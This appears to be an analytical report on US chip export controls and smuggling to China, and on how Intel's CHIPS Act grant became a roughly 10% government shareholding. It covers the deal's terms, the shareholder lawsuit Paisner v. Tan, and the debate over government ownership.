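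Chip smuggling is nevertheless a large business. Feith cited an estimate that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate was about 660,000, or roughly a third of China's computing power. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. The smuggling cases Feith described ran mainly through Southeast Asia, and he cited none from the Gulf. A few very large data centers with known owners are also easier to inspect than a chain of small resellers, so Sacks's answer is partly persuasive for the Gulf.

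In written answers to Schatz, Su said that AMD reviews every order for export compliance, checks customers against sanctions lists, collects sales records on indirect buyers and investigates further when it finds warning signs. Schatz asked how the government could make sure AMD's competitors did the same. Su replied that the government should have enough resources to monitor compliance and apply the rules consistently.

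Neither AMD's checks on its buyers nor a count of the racks would reveal who uses the chips over the internet. Feith named the Middle East among the places where Chinese companies can rent advanced chips they could not legally import. Smith had suggested at the hearing that export rules should require data centers to keep out the Chinese military and block certain uses, such as designing biological weapons.

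Remote access is a particular concern with HUMAIN because its business is renting out computing power, including to customers outside Saudi Arabia. Under the November 2026 rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies, AMD's ability to ship the next 250 megawatts may depend partly on who HUMAIN's customers are.

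## Intel's CHIPS grant and how it became a government shareholding

Intel's largest request to Washington was for money to build factories. Pat Gelsinger, then its chief executive, publicly argued for it from 2021 on. He said a chip factory cost at least 30% more to build and run in the United States than in Taiwan or South Korea, largely because governments there subsidized chipmakers. In January 2022 Intel announced a $20 billion project in Ohio, which Gelsinger said could grow to $100 billion with federal help. In June, with the CHIPS Act stuck in Congress, Intel postponed the groundbreaking ceremony. Congress passed the act the following month.

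Gelsinger also argued that American subsidies should favor American companies, and said in December 2021 that Taiwan was "not a stable place". He was targeting TSMC, which competed with Intel for the subsidies and also made some of Intel's chips. Congress let foreign companies apply, and TSMC won $6.6 billion, but Intel's award was the largest.

President Biden visited Intel's Arizona site in March 2024 to announce the preliminary terms: up to $8.5 billion in grants and up to $11 billion in loans, to support projects on which Intel planned to spend more than $100 billion over five years. The final contract, dated November 25, 2024, provided $7.865 billion in grants. Intel had decided not to take the loans. It had also won about $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the Defense Department, according to SiliconANGLE's *Intel warns of potential business risks related to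 US government’s investment* (2025). Its grants therefore totaled about $2.5 billion more than the amount announced in March.

Officials attributed the cut to Secure Enclave, which Congress had told the Commerce Department to fund from the CHIPS budget. Congress gave that instruction shortly before the March announcement, so it can't fully explain the cut. The New York Times reported that officials had also considered Intel's technology plans and customer demand. By November, Intel expected to spend nearly $90 billion by the end of the decade and the rest of its planned investment later. The grant barely changed as a share of planned spending, from about 8.5% in March to 8.7% in November.

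By that autumn, Gelsinger was complaining that Intel had invested $30 billion in American factories since the act passed and had received nothing from it. Intel got its first payments only after signing the final contract, and Gelsinger left the company within a week of the signing.

Intel presented Gelsinger's departure as a retirement. Board chair Frank Yeary said that Intel had much more work to do and needed to restore investor confidence. But Bloomberg reported that the directors had lost confidence in Gelsinger's turnaround plan and told him to retire or be dismissed, and Fortune (2025) reported that they were frustrated at losing market share to Nvidia. These accounts are plausible because Intel had just reported a quarterly loss of $16.6 billion. No public evidence connects his departure with the grant.

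### The demand that Tan resign

In March 2025, the month Tan took over, the Trump administration paused the unpaid part of the grant to renegotiate it. Intel had received about $2.2 billion by then, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026).

Tan's past soon made his position harder. In July his former company, Cadence, agreed to plead guilty to export violations and pay about $140 million. It had sold chip-design tools to a Chinese military university on a US blacklist while Tan was chief executive. Prosecutors did not charge him. Reuters had also reported in April that Tan and his funds had invested at least $200 million in hundreds of Chinese companies, some with military links. It found no evidence that he held shares in any company that the Treasury Department lists as off limits to American investors.

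In early August Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, wrote to Yeary to ask what the board had known about the Cadence case and whether it had made Tan sell his Chinese holdings. He pointed out that Intel was receiving federal grants and making chips for the military. On August 7 Trump wrote that Tan was "highly CONFLICTED and must resign, immediately". Trump had no legal power to dismiss the head of a private company, but he controlled billions of dollars that Intel was waiting for.

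Tan wrote to Intel's staff that day that there had been "a lot of misinformation" about his past roles and that he had always met the highest legal and ethical standards (Fortune, 2025). He could not count on his board's support either. Semafor's *Intel’s Lip-Bu Tan soothes Trump in Oval Office* (2025) reported that he had fallen out with some directors before resigning from the board in 2024, and that Intel insiders suspected the board of being behind damaging stories about him.

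On August 11, the day Trump confirmed the 15% arrangement with AMD and Nvidia, Tan went to the White House. He had contacted Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of Nvidia beforehand, according to Modern Diplomacy's *How Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Won Trump’s Backing* (2025). The meeting lasted about 40 minutes, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also attended. CTech reported that Trump asked Tan how he planned to turn Intel around. Trump afterwards called Tan's rise "an amazing story". He later said that he had asked for 10% of Intel at the meeting and that Tan had said he would consider it.

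About a week later David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, put the offer to Intel by phone. Intel's notes of a follow-up call with its chief financial officer appear in court records, which WIRED first reported and Stan (2026) summarized in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*. According to the notes, Shapiro warned against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and said that Trump expected to announce the deal on Friday. A summary for the directors recorded him as saying that they could refuse, but that "rejection will have consequences" he could not predict. He also told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers.

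The board recorded in its minutes that the economic terms were not attractive "in their current form". Two days later, on Friday, August 22, it approved the deal.

### What each side received

The government agreed to pay Intel $8.87 billion that it had already awarded, in return for 433.3 million shares at an average price of $20.47. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) for August 22 describes two blocks of shares. Intel issued the first at closing, for the unpaid part of the CHIPS grant, and put the second in escrow until the government makes the Secure Enclave payments. The table values the shares at $24.80, Intel's closing price on the day of the deal, and at $57.40, its closing price on November 27, 2026.

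| Block | Shares | Price per share | Paid to Intel | Value at $24.80 | Value at $57.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS grant | 274.6 million | $20.74 | $5.70 billion | $6.81 billion | $15.76 billion |
| Secure Enclave (escrow) | 158.7 million | $20.00 | $3.17 billion | $3.94 billion | $9.11 billion |
| Total | 433.3 million | $20.47 | $8.87 billion | $10.75 billion | $24.87 billion |

The government had a paper gain of about $1.9 billion on the first day and $16 billion in late November 2026, if it eventually receives all the escrowed shares. Intel put the total federal investment at $11.1 billion, including the $2.2 billion it had received earlier.

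Trump wrote that the United States had "paid nothing for these Shares". That is true if Intel was certain to receive the grant money anyway, in which case it gave away $10.75 billion of stock. If Intel would otherwise have received no more grant money, it sold the stock at a 17% discount, which cost its other shareholders $1.9 billion. With an even chance of payment, the expected cost was about $6.3 billion, before counting anything Intel gained from easier conditions. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had agreed on August 18 to buy $2 billion of new Intel shares at $23 each. At that price, the government's shares would have cost $9.97 billion, or $1.1 billion more than the government paid.

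Intel calls the stake 9.9%, measured against the roughly 4,377 million shares that existed before the deal. The stake is 9.0% if the new shares are included. Intel has since issued more shares to other investors and employees and had 5,026 million outstanding in April 2026, so the full stake is now nearer 8.5%.

The government gets no board seat and no special right to information. It must vote for the board's nominees and proposals, with some exceptions. It may vote freely on a proposal that would break the agreement, make it harder for Intel to carry out, or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the US government. These terms keep officials out of most company decisions, but they also protect the directors, because a rival slate would need about 55% of the shares the government does not own if every share were voted.

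The government also received a warrant to buy 240.5 million more shares at $20 each, which it can exercise only if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51% within five years. At a share price of $57.40, exercising the warrant would give the government a profit of about $9 billion at the other shareholders' expense. Fortune (2025) reported that four former Intel directors had called for the company to spin off its factories two weeks before the deal. The November 2024 contract already restricted such a sale and required Intel to keep at least 50.1% of the foundry business if it became a separate private company. The new deal replaced most of that protection with a financial penalty that grows as Intel's share price rises.

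In exchange, the government released Intel from most of its obligations under the 2024 contract. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) for August 27, the government dropped the project milestones after Intel certified that it had spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs. The government also dropped most workforce requirements and its claim to a share of Intel's cash flow above set thresholds. Intel still may not use the money for dividends, share buybacks or factories abroad, and the limits on expansion and joint research in countries such as China remain. Intel received the whole $5.695 billion that day.

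The government still has to pay the Secure Enclave money in stages, and Intel still has to do the work. If the government doesn't pay all of it, for whatever reason, it gets half of the remaining escrowed shares free and Intel cancels the other half. If it had paid none of the money, the government's half would be worth about $4.6 billion at the late November price.

### Paisner v. Tan

On March 5, 2026, Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued Tan, Intel's other directors, Lutnick and the Commerce Department in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specializes in company law. The suit is derivative, so Paisner is suing on Intel's behalf and any damages would go to the company. According to The D&O Diary (2026), he alleges that the directors breached their duties by giving the government $11 billion of stock for no meaningful consideration. He wrote in the complaint that the board had "caved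 to the government's extortion".

Paisner also argues that no law allows the government to acquire shares in Intel, so the contract is void and the board had no authority to sign it. He says the grant payments were only a pretext, because Intel had already earned the money or had a right to it. He also objects to the voting agreement, which he says the board included for its own benefit.

The Commerce Department moved the case to the federal district court in Delaware on April 10, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026) lists two motions to dismiss filed on May 21, one by Intel and its directors and the other by Lutnick and his department. Intel argues that its board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. The Justice Department, which represents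 the government defendants, argues that the CHIPS Act expressly allows the arrangement. The court has scheduled a hearing for December 10, 2026. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss generally assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so the hearing is unlikely to settle what Shapiro meant.

Intel's account of the bargaining is plausible. Shapiro may have called the terms final, but the board's words "in their current form" suggest that it hoped to change them. Getting the money at once, without milestones, was valuable because Intel's Ohio factories were years behind schedule. But the government had asked for about a tenth of Intel and got it, so the board seems to have won more on timing and conditions than on price. Tan also said "I don't need the grant" in a video that the Commerce Department released three days after the deal,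 according to Reuters' *Intel warns US stake could hurt international sales, future grants* (2025). If that was true, Intel had less reason to issue so much stock to get it.

Paisner faces a difficulty of his own, because the more serious the government's threat was, the easier it is to defend the directors for giving in. If they had refused, Intel might have lost the grants, its chief executive and perhaps government business. Delaware courts usually defer to directors who make an honest and informed decision, even a bad one. They defer much less if directors knowingly break the law or put their own interests first. Paisner could point out that Tan had been fighting for his job and that the voting agreement makes the directors harder to replace. Evidence of coercion is more useful to him against the Commerce Department than against the directors.

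The claim that the purchase was illegal does not depend on anyone's motives. The CHIPS Act lets the commerce secretary make grants and "other transactions" on terms the secretary considers appropriate. That broad language gives the government a serious argument, although the act does not mention taking shares in exchange for a grant. Taylor-Kale (2026), who was a senior Pentagon official under Biden, welcomed the lawsuit in *Trump administration’s dealing in companies is on shaky ground*. She argues that earlier governments used such laws to offer support that did not dilute shareholders. The administration has made about 30 deals for stakes in companies, she wrote, so a ruling against it could affect many companies besides Intel. Intel warned investors in August 2025 that a court, Congress or a later administration could find the transaction unauthorized or void.

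### Whether the government should own part of Intel

It seems fair for taxpayers to share in the profit from a chip factory if they bear some of the risk. In 2022, Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, proposed that companies receiving CHIPS money should give the government warrants or shares. The Senate did not adopt his amendment, but he welcomed the Intel deal in 2025. A White House spokesperson said Trump was securing "the best bargain for the American taxpayer". The government's stake has a paper gain of $16 billion, so the financial case looks strong so far.

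The 2024 contract already gave taxpayers a share of unusually high cash flows and let the government withhold money if Intel did not build, so the shareholding is less of an improvement on an ordinary grant than it looks. The shares will pay more if Intel's stock does well, but they don't oblige the company to finish a factory in Ohio. In a September 2025 letter to Lutnick published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that Trump had given Intel billions "with no meaningful strings attached". She was right about most of the construction and workforce conditions, though the restrictions on China and share buybacks survived.

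Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the deal "straight-up coercion" (Rosciglione, 2026, *Trump Team’s Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court*). He objects that companies under this kind of pressure make decisions to please politicians. The voting agreement also leaves the Commerce Department with a conflict of interest, because the department both holds the Intel shares and decides whether AMD, Intel's main competitor in processors, may export its accelerators.

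Intel listed further risks when it announced the deal. It made 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, and foreign governments might treat a company partly owned by Washington differently, for example under their subsidy laws. Other public bodies might also want shares in return for their grants. Intel lost an accounting benefit as well, because a grant reduces a factory's recorded cost and therefore its later depreciation charges, while money from selling shares does not. Intel also warned that the government's stake, together with its power over laws and regulations, might deter other companies from a merger or similar deal.

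Intel must hand over the escrowed shares at $20 each, so it records a loss when their market price rises. It booked a $1.09 billion loss on them in the first quarter of 2026, and INDmoney attributed most of a second-quarter net loss of $11.0 billion to the same item. Intel pays no cash for these losses, but they reflect a transfer of value from its other shareholders to the government.

Intel's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 rose 21% from a year earlier to $16.5 billion, and its data center revenue rose 78% to $7.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). Foundry revenue grew 58% to $6.7 billion, although this includes chips made for the rest of Intel. It is hard to say how much the government's stake contributed to this growth. The money helped, and the administration's support may have reassured customers, but demand for server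 processors was also strong.

On October 30, the day after those results, Intel's shares fell 28.58%, their second-largest daily fall on record (梁, 2026, *52年来最惨的一天，暴跌28%英特尔冤不冤？*). Intel had forecast lower revenue for the fourth quarter and said a large increase in capital spending would keep its free cash flow from turning positive in 2027. Even after a further decline in November, the shares were worth 2.8 times what the government had paid. The government has been free to sell its released shares through broad public offerings since late August 2026. Intel has already collected the whole CHIPS grant and will have to pay for most of its 2027 expansion from other sources.
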